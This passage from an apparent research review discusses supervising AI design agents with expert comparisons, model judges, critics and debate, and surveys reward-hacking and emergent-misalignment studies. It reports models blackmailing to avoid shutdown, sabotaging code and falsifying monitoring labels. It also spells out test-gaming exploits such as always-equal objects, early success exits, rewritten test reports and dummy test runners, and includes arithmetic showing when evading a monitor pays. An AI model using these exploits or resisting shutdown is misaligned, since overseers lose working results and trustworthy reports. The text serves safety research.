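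Inside that range, the model can recombine familiar connections into new circuits. Some of these had up to three times the figure of merit (a combined performance score) of known circuits. Imitation supplied plausible candidates, and SPICE simulation identified the good ones. Combining the two needs fewer expert examples than imitation alone, because the model only has to learn from them what a workable circuit looks like.

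### What a few hundred comparisons can teach

Comparing two designs is less work than creating one, but it still takes expert time. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to compare two circuits properly, 500 comparisons take about a month of full-time work.

Suppose 1% of circuits have a particular fault. A reward model can learn about the fault only from pairs in which exactly one circuit has it, which are about 2% of random pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). A set of 500 comparisons would contain about ten such pairs. OpenAI's contractors ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and a set that size, with one comparison per prompt, would contain about 650.

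No number of comparisons can make up for faults that the expert overlooks. If an expert comparing a sound circuit with a faulty one spots the fault half the time and otherwise picks at random, the sound circuit wins 75% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then learns a penalty of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 points. A faulty circuit that gains 1.5 points for its small area would score higher than a sound one without that advantage, and an optimiser would choose it. More comparisons of the same quality would only make the estimate of this penalty more precise.

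A small number of comparisons can be enough when the judgment depends on a few known measurements. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), a model learned preferences between candidate drugs from four properties, including how strongly each molecule binds to its target. With 1,200 comparisons, a fifth of them held back for testing, it reached 95.75% accuracy in one test. However, the researchers derived the comparisons from experts' rankings of the molecules. Ranking just 50 molecules yields 1,225 pairs, and many of the held-back answers follow logically from the others. The model also uses only the four properties, so an expert who distrusts a molecule for another reason can't convey that through the comparisons.

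An engineer may also have no preference to report. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes up the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that it can be rational to leave two options unranked, and that forcing a choice violates this kind of rationality. Suppose an engineer can't say whether a fast amplifier that runs hot is better than a slow one that stays cool. Making the fast one run slightly cooler improves it, but the engineer may still be unable to rank it against the slow one. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives every design a single number. If it scores the first two amplifiers equally, it must score the improved one above the slow one, and an optimiser will act on a preference that the engineer never had.

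Some CAD researchers use preference-learning algorithms but replace the human comparisons with automated checks. *CAD-Judge* (2025) trains on accept-or-reject results from a CAD compiler. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) adapts five training methods, some developed for human preferences, to learn from a CAD program's constraint solver, which checks whether the dimensions and relations in a sketch, such as two lines being parallel, fully determine its shape. The solver can label as many examples as training needs. But when two sketches are both fully determined, it may still take an engineer to tell whether only one of them changes sensibly when a dimension is edited.

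### How far experts and model judges agree

Before a model takes over an expert's ratings, someone has to find out whether it gives the same ones. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

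*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) compared four people with a model judge, Google's Gemma 3. All five rated pictures of phone stands and beams from 1 to 5 for how much the structure branched like a tree. The paper measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance. For the phone stands, kappa was 0.24 to 0.58 between pairs of people, but only 0.12 to 0.16 between the judge and each person. For the beams, it was 0.22 to 0.32 between pairs of people and −0.11 to 0.02 between the judge and each person.

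On the beams, people gave an average score of 2.97 and the model judge gave 3.00, so a researcher who compared only averages might have concluded that the model could replace the people. But the judge gave middling scores to most designs, while people used 1 and 5 more often. In one phone-stand run, the judge gave its top score to a disordered structure that the human designer did not accept.

These ratings concerned appearance, which anyone can see in a picture. People might agree more about whether a beam is strong enough, because that question has a correct answer, or they might agree less, because the answer isn't visible. Gemma 3 is also fairly small and well behind the best models of late 2026.

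Simpler questions tend to produce higher agreement. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026), GPT-5 and human experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 93.37% of the parts they checked. This figure isn't corrected for chance. If each had passed 90% of the parts at random, they would have agreed on 82% of them.

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) also limited what reviewers judged. Five postgraduate researchers opened 125 parts in CAD software and judged whether each met every requirement stated in its prompt. They were told to treat anything the prompt left open as the designer's free choice. This makes the verdicts more consistent but excludes the unwritten requirements for which a company most needs an expert. The group passed 98 parts and failed 27. Those 27 failures are a small sample for checking an automatic test, since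 a test that caught them all could still miss about one in ten failures in a larger set.

Expert time is often scarcer than that. *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark on reading engineering diagrams, had one domain expert score 15 outputs to check its model judges. The judges' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.67 with the expert's. With only 15 outputs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.88, so the judges could be nearly useless or very good.

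### Reviewing steps and applying written rules

A score for the finished design can reinforce a bad decision made along the way. In one of Stewart and colleagues' runs, the agent changed three settings to make a phone stand more branched. Two of the changes were sound, but the third enlarged the radius of the density filter, a safeguard that averages each element with its neighbours. The agent expected a larger radius to make the struts thinner, when in fact it makes them thicker. The judge's score still rose from 2 to 4, apparently because of the other two changes, and the agent enlarged the radius twice more. It reversed course only after the score had fallen to 3. An engineer reviewing each decision could have caught the error at the first revision.

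Reviewing every step takes far more human work than scoring the result. When OpenAI researchers tried it on mathematics problems in 2023, people labelled about 800,000 steps. Few design teams could pay engineers to do anything similar, but tools can check some steps for them. *AnaFlow* (Ahmadzadeh, Chen and Gielen, 2025) divides the sizing of an amplifier among several language-model agents. One agent specifies how each transistor should operate, and another runs a quick simulation to check that it does, before any slower test of the full circuit. The simulator reliably detects a transistor that isn't operating as specified, but it can't check whether the first agent's specification was right, so a competent reviewer still has to judge that.

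Written principles are another way to apply a small amount of human judgment to many designs. Anthropic introduced the approach for chatbots in 2022, using a model to compare answers against a written list of principles and produce the preference labels. Engineering already has many written rules, but a model may not follow them. Stewart and colleagues instructed their agent never to set the filter radius below 1.5. In one run it recommended 1.0 and then 0.5, and acknowledged the limit only at the third revision.

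One line of ordinary code could have enforced that limit. A model is more useful for principles that nobody can reduce to a number, such as leaving a sensible safety margin or keeping code easy to repair. The earlier agreement studies matter for these principles because someone has to confirm that the model applies them as an experienced engineer would. Developers can also train principles into a model's general character, but that helps only if the character carries over to design work.

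### A model critic for amplifiers

*Can an Actor-Critic Optimization Framework Improve Analog Design?* (Dutta, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic on four amplifier designs with 12 to 21 adjustable values each. One language model, the actor, proposes a range for every value. A second, the critic, checks the ranges and repairs any that are illegal, too narrow or too loose. A standard optimiser then picks designs within the approved ranges, and SPICE simulates them. The critic writes a short note on the results, which is added to the actor's next prompt.

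The score is zero when an amplifier meets its targets for gain, bandwidth, stability and power, and negative otherwise. Dutta and colleagues averaged the score over the ten best designs from each run and compared their system with a version of LEDRO, an earlier method that uses one model without a separate critic. The average scores on the four circuits were −0.19, −0.52, −0.13 and −0.24 with the critic, and −0.24, −0.64, −0.44 and −0.44 with LEDRO. The system with the critic was 39% closer to the targets on average.

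The critic probably accounts for only part of the difference in results. The two systems also carry different information from one round to the next, and the system with the critic uses the language model more for the same number of simulations. Some of the critic's work, such as keeping values within allowed limits, doesn't need a language model.

The benefit also depended on the model. On the largest circuit, GPT-4o mini scored −0.36 with the critic and −0.64 with LEDRO. GPT-5 scored −0.27 and −0.32, a difference about as large as the statistical uncertainty. This may be because a stronger model makes fewer of the mistakes a critic can easily catch, but one circuit isn't enough evidence to establish that.

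Dutta and colleagues also scored a human expert's amplifier for each of the four circuits, and the critic's system scored higher on all of them. On the first circuit, the expert's amplifier had more bandwidth and a larger stability margin, while the system's designs had more gain and used less power. The score weights gain three times as heavily as anything else and gives no credit for exceeding a target, so a customer with other priorities might have chosen the expert's design.

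### Whether a critic adds independent judgment

Dutta and colleagues use the same language model, under different prompts, to propose designs and to critique them, though they call the critic independent. Reviewing a proposal afresh under a separate prompt helps the model notice careless errors, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Critics from different companies share much of their training text, including the same textbooks and public code. Suppose every critic misses the same 20% of faults because the shared text omits or misdescribes them, and each also misses a random 30% of the rest. One critic then misses 44% of faults. If three critics erred independently at that rate, only 8.5% of faults would escape all three. Because they share the 20%, about 22% escape all three, and adding more critics cannot bring the figure below 20%. The 20% is invented, but models do share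 readings that may be wrong, as in the earlier pulse-detector example.

*Enginuity* never lets a model grade its own answers, because model judges tend to favour outputs from their own family. This removes favouritism but doesn't help when the judge and the model being judged lack the same knowledge. Stewart and colleagues also used a judge from a different model family than their designer model, and its ratings of the beams still had almost no relation to people's ratings.

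A critic that runs a new simulation or tries an untested input gains information the designer lacked. The amplifier experiment was informative for a similar reason, because SPICE measured whether the advice had helped. Where no such measurement exists, a critic's approval is only as reliable as the critic's record on past designs whose faults somebody eventually found.

### Debate and weak supervision

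OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more expertise than their judges. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend.

Debate suits some design questions very well. If one model states that a queue signals "full" at eight items, its opponent can win by supplying a sequence of seven that triggers the signal. A simulator confirms the failure, so the judge only has to understand the request. Other claims, such as "this layout will be easy to repair", have no such decisive counterexample and could lead to a long exchange that only an experienced engineer could judge. And when the opponent finds no failing input, the circuit may be correct or the opponent may not have searched well enough.

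AaLLM similarly chooses component values using a Designer, a Critic that challenges it and an Evaluator that settles their disagreements. The system met its targets in 91.6% of tests. That figure describes the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the arguments helped. The Evaluator is another language model, whereas debate as an oversight method is meant to help a person judge.

Weak supervision trains a strong model on labels from a less capable source. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor, though worse than when it learned from correct answers. The gains were smallest when the task was to predict people's preferences. A strong model can outperform its supervisor when it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Random errors in the labels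 tend to cancel out, but the model learns consistent ones. If junior engineers always approve amplifiers that become unstable in the cold, a model trained on their verdicts will probably approve them too.

Engineering would be a good place to test weak supervision, because simulation can show whether the student surpassed its teacher. In most of the design systems described so far, a large general model writes or checks examples for a smaller specialist, so they offer little evidence on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Weak supervision may work less well for circuit design than for ordinary language, because few circuit designs are public and a model may have less knowledge of amplifiers for weak labels to draw out.

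### Circuits that work and that nobody understands

Radio-frequency chips send and receive wireless signals, and much of their area consists of metal shapes that guide, split or filter those signals. Engineers usually start from standard shapes and adjust their dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Nature Communications, December 2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues started from the desired behaviour instead and used deep learning to find a shape that produces it.

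The resulting shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that Sengupta later compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code, and that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. IEEE IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, argues that nobody has reason to believe the traditional approach of templates and intuition is optimal.

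USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a search that uses no training data and works across several of a chip's metal layers, whereas the earlier Princeton designs used one. *K-TRAIL* (2026), another simulator-guided method for such circuits, cites a 2026 paper from the Princeton group on amplifiers whose style can be adjusted from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Engineers could use that control to measure how much performance they give up for a layout they can follow.

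Understanding a circuit matters less when people can test it thoroughly. An engineer with the right instruments can measure an amplifier's gain, bandwidth and efficiency without knowing why its shape works. The response usually changes smoothly with frequency, so engineers can infer much of it from measurements at 100 frequencies. Expert opinion of the layout adds little to such measurements, and an expert who rejected unfamiliar shapes would have rejected these designs. Understanding the circuit still helps engineers repair it and predict its behaviour in conditions they did not test, such as ageing or a new neighbouring component.

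Large digital circuits can be much harder to judge. Their outputs needn't change smoothly, so a correct output for one input doesn't guarantee a correct output for a similar one. If a controller is too complicated to follow and has too many states to test or prove correct, engineers have no good way to find a fault that appears only after a rare sequence of events. Preference labels wouldn't help, because the people giving them can't see the fault either. Ordinary text may contain no similar designs for a critic to learn from. The remaining options are to break the circuit into parts small enough to prove correct, or to have the system design it so that people can follow it.

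### Keeping a design readable as it grows

The easiest way to help people understand a model's design is to have the model explain it. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues say human designers hesitate to trust results they can't interpret, so they had their agents give reasons for each change to an amplifier. But a model can give a false reason for a design that works. In another of Stewart and colleagues' phone-stand runs, the agent halved the stiffness of the material and explained that this promotes thinner struts. In this type of optimisation, halving the stiffness everywhere doubles how far every candidate bends but doesn't change which shape is best. The final stand was among the successful ones, so its quality gave no reason to doubt the explanation.

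The stepwise refinement system of Li and colleagues, described earlier for its formal contracts, produces explanations that software has checked. Starting from the contract, a program asks a language model narrow questions about the design, one at a time. A proof tool checks each answer. The program changes the circuit only if the proof succeeds, and the language model never edits the circuit directly.

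For the greatest-common-divisor circuit mentioned earlier, which stores the numbers a and b, the main steps were:

1. The model proposed three cases, in which a is larger, b is larger or they are equal. The tool proved that these cover every possibility.
2. For the first case, the model proposed replacing a with a − b. The tool proved that this preserves the greatest common divisor and reduces the sum of the two numbers.
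3. The second case works the same way with the numbers swapped. In the third, nothing changes, because both registers already hold the answer.

The system records the reason for every step and links each line of the finished code to the decision and requirement behind it. In effect, a proof tool checks the intermediate steps. An engineer who doubts a line can look up why it is there instead of reconstructing the reasoning from the code.

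A circuit can be readable and correct but still inefficient. If the two stored numbers are 255 and 1, for example, repeated subtraction takes 254 clock ticks. Li and colleagues' search does not yet take speed, area or power into account. Optimizing for them could lead to stranger circuits, although each step would still need a proof. The system also handles only one clock at a time, so engineers have to split up designs that use several. Li and colleagues measured how many circuits passed, how much text the models generated and how long the proofs took, but not whether the record helps engineers find mistakes faster, which is the main thing a company short of reviewers would want to know.

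### Rewards from the world instead of prior judgment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human ratings holds AI systems back. An expert who rates a proposal before anyone tries it is giving what they call a prejudgment. A system trained on prejudgments can't learn a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of the system's actions. Their examples include exam results for a teaching assistant and measurements of strength for a system that designs materials.

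The radio-frequency circuits fit this argument well. Many engineers would presumably have rejected a layout that looked like a QR code on sight, but simulation and measurement showed that it worked. Silver and Sutton's own main example, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, still started from human examples, about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof tool.

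In design, though, a grounded reward is often less direct than the term suggests. Silver and Sutton count readings from a materials simulator as grounded, but a simulator is a set of human assumptions made in advance. Excellent readings don't guarantee a sound design, as the floating solar panels showed. Choosing and weighting the measurements, as with the triple weight on gain in the amplifier study, also prejudges the goal, even if nobody rates an individual design.

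Silver and Sutton accept that rewards need human guidance. They suggest that a neural network could build a reward from many measurements to suit the user's goal, then adjust it based on how satisfied the user reports being. A little human feedback could then steer a large amount of automatic learning, and people could correct a bad reward when they noticed the harm. They add that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that systems acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

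Feedback given after a design has been tried is still human judgment, but it draws on evidence that a rating given beforehand lacks. A technician who has repaired a hundred failed amplifiers knows things that no reviewer could have seen in the drawings. It would be wasteful to wait for each new system to learn such things from its own failures. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, points out that people learn much of what they know from others, through language. A designer who reads a failure report can guard against the fault without reproducing it.

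Correction by trial and error works best when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. A health assistant trained with a poor reward might annoy its user within a week, but a chip-design model trained with a reward that omits ageing could finish several generations of chips before the first one starts to fail for customers.

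## Whether good and bad habits carry over between design work and other tasks

A company that can't check every design depends partly on what the model reports. An agent that notices a gap in a testbench can mention it or exploit it, and the company may never find out which it did. Engineers would save a lot of checking if the honesty that chat models learn held when the reward came from a circuit simulator. A general model that learns to exploit testbenches might also behave worse at other tasks, such as answering medical questions or managing someone's files.

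High scores in training don't show which habit a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a model rewarded when a circuit passes its tests may have learned to build circuits that work or only circuits that pass, and nobody can tell which until a test has a gap that would let a faulty circuit through.

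### Honesty learned in conversation

In tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's failures largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. This training had been enough for a chatbot, but not for a model that reads email and acts on its own through software tools. A design agent also works through tools, so chat training alone may leave the same gap.

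Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude turned down an unethical shortcut much like the ones in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave good reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%.

A less direct method worked better: training on new conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice cut misconduct to roughly 1%. Achieving the same result with near-copies of the test had taken about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour.

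People wrote very little of the training material. Claude drafted the conversations and then rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, misconduct stayed at 19%. Training on machine-written articles about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. So one carefully written statement of principles can replace many human labels, which is encouraging for fields with few people to supply them.

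Training fixes for other faults can also work outside the tests used to develop them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to counter ten failures, including deception and flattery, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on larger models.

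None of this shows that a model trained on a design reward would stay honest. The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* posed dramatic moral choices, such as whether to blackmail someone or frame them for a crime. A design agent faces more mundane choices, such as whether to exploit a gap in a testbench, and may not recognise them as moral. The improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks chosen to discourage harmful behaviour. A SPICE reward with a loophole would encourage cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack under such conditions.

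Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test that gave the AI character a different name, apparently because the model associated its safety training with the character called Claude. A design company that gives the model its own product name might therefore lose some of the benefit of that training. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. Adding descriptions of simulators and synthesis software would be easy to test.

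Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic seven months later, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious method generalised badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Circuit design is less like the training conversations than any of these tests are, so Lindsey's summary seems the safer guide.

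Real incidents support that caution. In cybersecurity tests disclosed in July and August 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems and took other unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence about released products. But a narrow technical goal resembles a design brief much more than a blackmail story does. In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels for AI monitoring.

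Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can produce this pattern even in a model that understands the rules. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 20% of hard circuit tasks, for an average reward of 0.2. If it tampers with the testbench, it always passes, but a monitor catches it 30% of the time and changes the reward from 1 to −1. Tampering then gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, twice that of honest work. On easier tasks, where the agent honestly succeeds 60% of the time, honest work gives the higher average reward. Baum adds that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Such an agent would answer questions about engineering ethics very well and still tamper with the testbench.

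### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Researchers found in early 2025 that training a model in one narrow bad habit can cause bad behavior in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. One explanation is that a model can play many characters, and learning to do one harmful thing makes it more like a character who would do others.

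In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether ordinary reward hacking could have the same effect. They told a model about several exploits, either in its prompt or through machine-written documents added to its training. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked. One exploit returned an object that compared as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. Others ended the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrote the test report to show every test as passed.

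When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code written for safety research. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied preference learning with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in complex tasks that involved tools. Tests limited to chats would have missed the remaining misbehavior. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

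Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that using the exploit is acceptable, also worked. The model still learns the exploit, but the misconduct mostly doesn't spread to other tasks, presumably because doing something permitted doesn't imply bad character. Anthropic has since used the method in training its production models.

Inoculation may keep a model honest on other tasks, but it still leaves a design company with circuits that earned the reward by exploiting the testbench and don't work. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that removing the permission after training almost eliminated cheating. But performance on the real task fell early in training and only partly recovered, possibly because the model had spent that time practising the exploit.

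### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how a repaired model can seem safe in tests and still misbehave elsewhere. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples, it did so 22.3% of the time. Misaligned answers to such prompts also persisted after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

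The trigger can also be non-technical. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could also bring the misconduct back, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. These effects were weaker when the model trained on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, or when the training examples included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought back the most misconduct produced internal activity in the model closest to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

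If a model picked up bad habits from circuit training, it would probably show them when given Verilog, a simulator log or a request to meet timing. Standard safety tests contain few of these, while a design agent sees them in almost every prompt. Passing conversational tests would therefore be weak evidence that the model behaves well in design work. However, Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial experiments, and the bad behavior could be much rarer in a model that has had a large company's full safety training.

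### Attempts to repeat the result

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with openly available models, as Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The experiment used the Olmo 3 family, whose training is fully public, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family. Most of the models learned to cheat on programming-contest problems, but wider misconduct appeared inconsistently.

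One of the worst models, a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo, averaged 12.8% misconduct across six tests. Most of this came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. A second training run with the same settings but a different random seed produced 39% on the colleague test, so chance in training had a large effect.

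Golechha and colleagues also noticed a side effect of the drift penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Models trained with a strong penalty still learned to cheat, but in their written reasoning they described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the exploit, and wider misconduct was more common among them.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks without telling the models about any exploits. No single trick was supposed to work on every task. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. In one set of tasks, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

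Both models cheated on new coding tasks much more often than before training. In a task that involved getting extra processors for a calculation, a trained model worked out answers before the timer started, much like the GPU kernels that kept work out of the measured time. But both models scored close to zero on the six misconduct tests, except on one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the models, partway through training, that cheating was a sign of a dangerous AI. The models soon went back to cheating, and their other behavior did not change.

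### How little it takes to start

A model can learn to reward hack before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it receives both the solution file and the test file. It can find a correct expression or edit one of the files so that a wrong expression passes, and checking the arithmetic shows which it did.

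Khalifa and colleagues collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated. Models trained to imitate these examples hardly cheated at first. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, one seven-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of problems. Without the imitation stage, the same reinforcement learning did not teach the model to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the imitation data, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

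Models varied widely in how susceptible they were to learning to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest despite the contaminated examples, while two of the eight tested models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. Among answers from the seven-billion-parameter model that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model had disabled the test on the number puzzles, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers into its code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general tendency to exploit scores. Yudelson and Ivanov also saw their models invent new exploits, but they describe what the models learned as a toolkit of tricks, because the models often gave up after one attempt when a task looked unfamiliar.

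For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since the two models were about equally able to cheat, the gap came from how readily they did it.

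These findings matter for circuit datasets because their builders also have large models write examples and keep the ones that pass a testbench. This filter rejects honest attempts that fail the testbench but keeps examples that pass by cheating. *Countdown-Code* could remove the cheats afterwards because checking the arithmetic identifies every one. The equivalent check for a circuit is often a proof that it matches a trusted design, and such a design may not exist.

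Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Searches that keep a pool of earlier designs show the model similar records. If these results carry over, engineers should delete any exploit they find in the pool, because marking it as rejected may not stop later attempts from copying it.

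### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How the models learned to cheat | What the researchers then measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompts about exploits, then reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks | Wider misconduct | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | The same method on public contest problems | Wider misconduct | Uneven, mostly on one or two tests |
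| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning alone, on varied coding tasks | Cheating on new tasks and wider misconduct | More cheating, almost no wider misconduct |
| EleutherAI | Fine-tuning on examples of exploits | Cheating with new kinds of exploit | Common in GPT-OSS, rare in Qwen |
| Khalifa and colleagues | A few cheating examples, then reinforcement learning | Cheating on other coding problems | Up to 41% of passing answers |

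All three studies that tested for cheating on new coding tasks found more of it, at least in some models. The disagreement is over whether cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct, which only the first three studies in the table tested.

Like Yudelson and Ivanov, Golechha and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 120b. When they described the exploits in the prompt, wider misconduct barely rose in this model, which is close to what Yudelson and Ivanov found. Much of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from Olmo. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 do become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them directly on bad examples.

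Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that telling a model about exploits matters, because documents that discuss "reward hacking" may teach it to see many separate tricks as one trait and to associate that trait with malicious AIs. Golechha and colleagues found some evidence for this. In two of the four models they trained on such documents, misconduct rose before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise. But Olmo also misbehaved when it was told about the exploits only in the prompt, so training on the documents isn't necessary for misconduct.

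Scale and realism could also matter. Anthropic used its own models and production tasks, which nobody outside the company can inspect, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. No two of these studies differ in only one respect, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this might eventually allow a direct comparison.

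*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a design company that starts from one of these models could bring the habit back by training it further on the company's own testbenches.

### What a test in engineering design would measure

All of these studies trained models on text, computer programs or number puzzles, and none used circuits or mechanical parts. Khalifa and colleagues say it is an open question whether such habits spread beyond code. The findings probably apply best to RTL design, because RTL is a kind of code and an agent that edits RTL files and reads test results works much like the agents in these experiments. They are a weaker guide to a model that chooses transistor sizes or the shape of a bracket.

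Learning to exploit a physics simulator may also cause less misconduct on other tasks than learning to exploit a test suite. A program that forces every test to pass is obviously illegitimate, and a model that writes one has probably read many texts that call this cheating. A model that adds thin slivers to a solar panel may have learned only that they raise the score. If misconduct spreads because the model takes on the character of a cheat, an exploit it doesn't recognise as cheating should affect its other behaviour less. Results from inoculation prompting support this idea, as does the finding that Olmo misbehaved more when it reasoned openly about the exploit. The GPT-OSS result counts against it, since that model wrote "let's cheat" and then behaved normally on other tasks.

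A direct test would train copies of one general model on the same circuit tasks. One copy would have a testbench with a known gap, and another would have the same testbench with the gap closed. The measure of interest is

spread = misconduct rate after training with the gap − misconduct rate after training without it

The second copy is an essential control because any heavy training on circuits might change a model's behaviour. Golechha and colleagues included such a control, and in one case it drifted slightly towards misconduct. A third copy, trained with the gap and with permission to use it, would show whether inoculation works for circuits.

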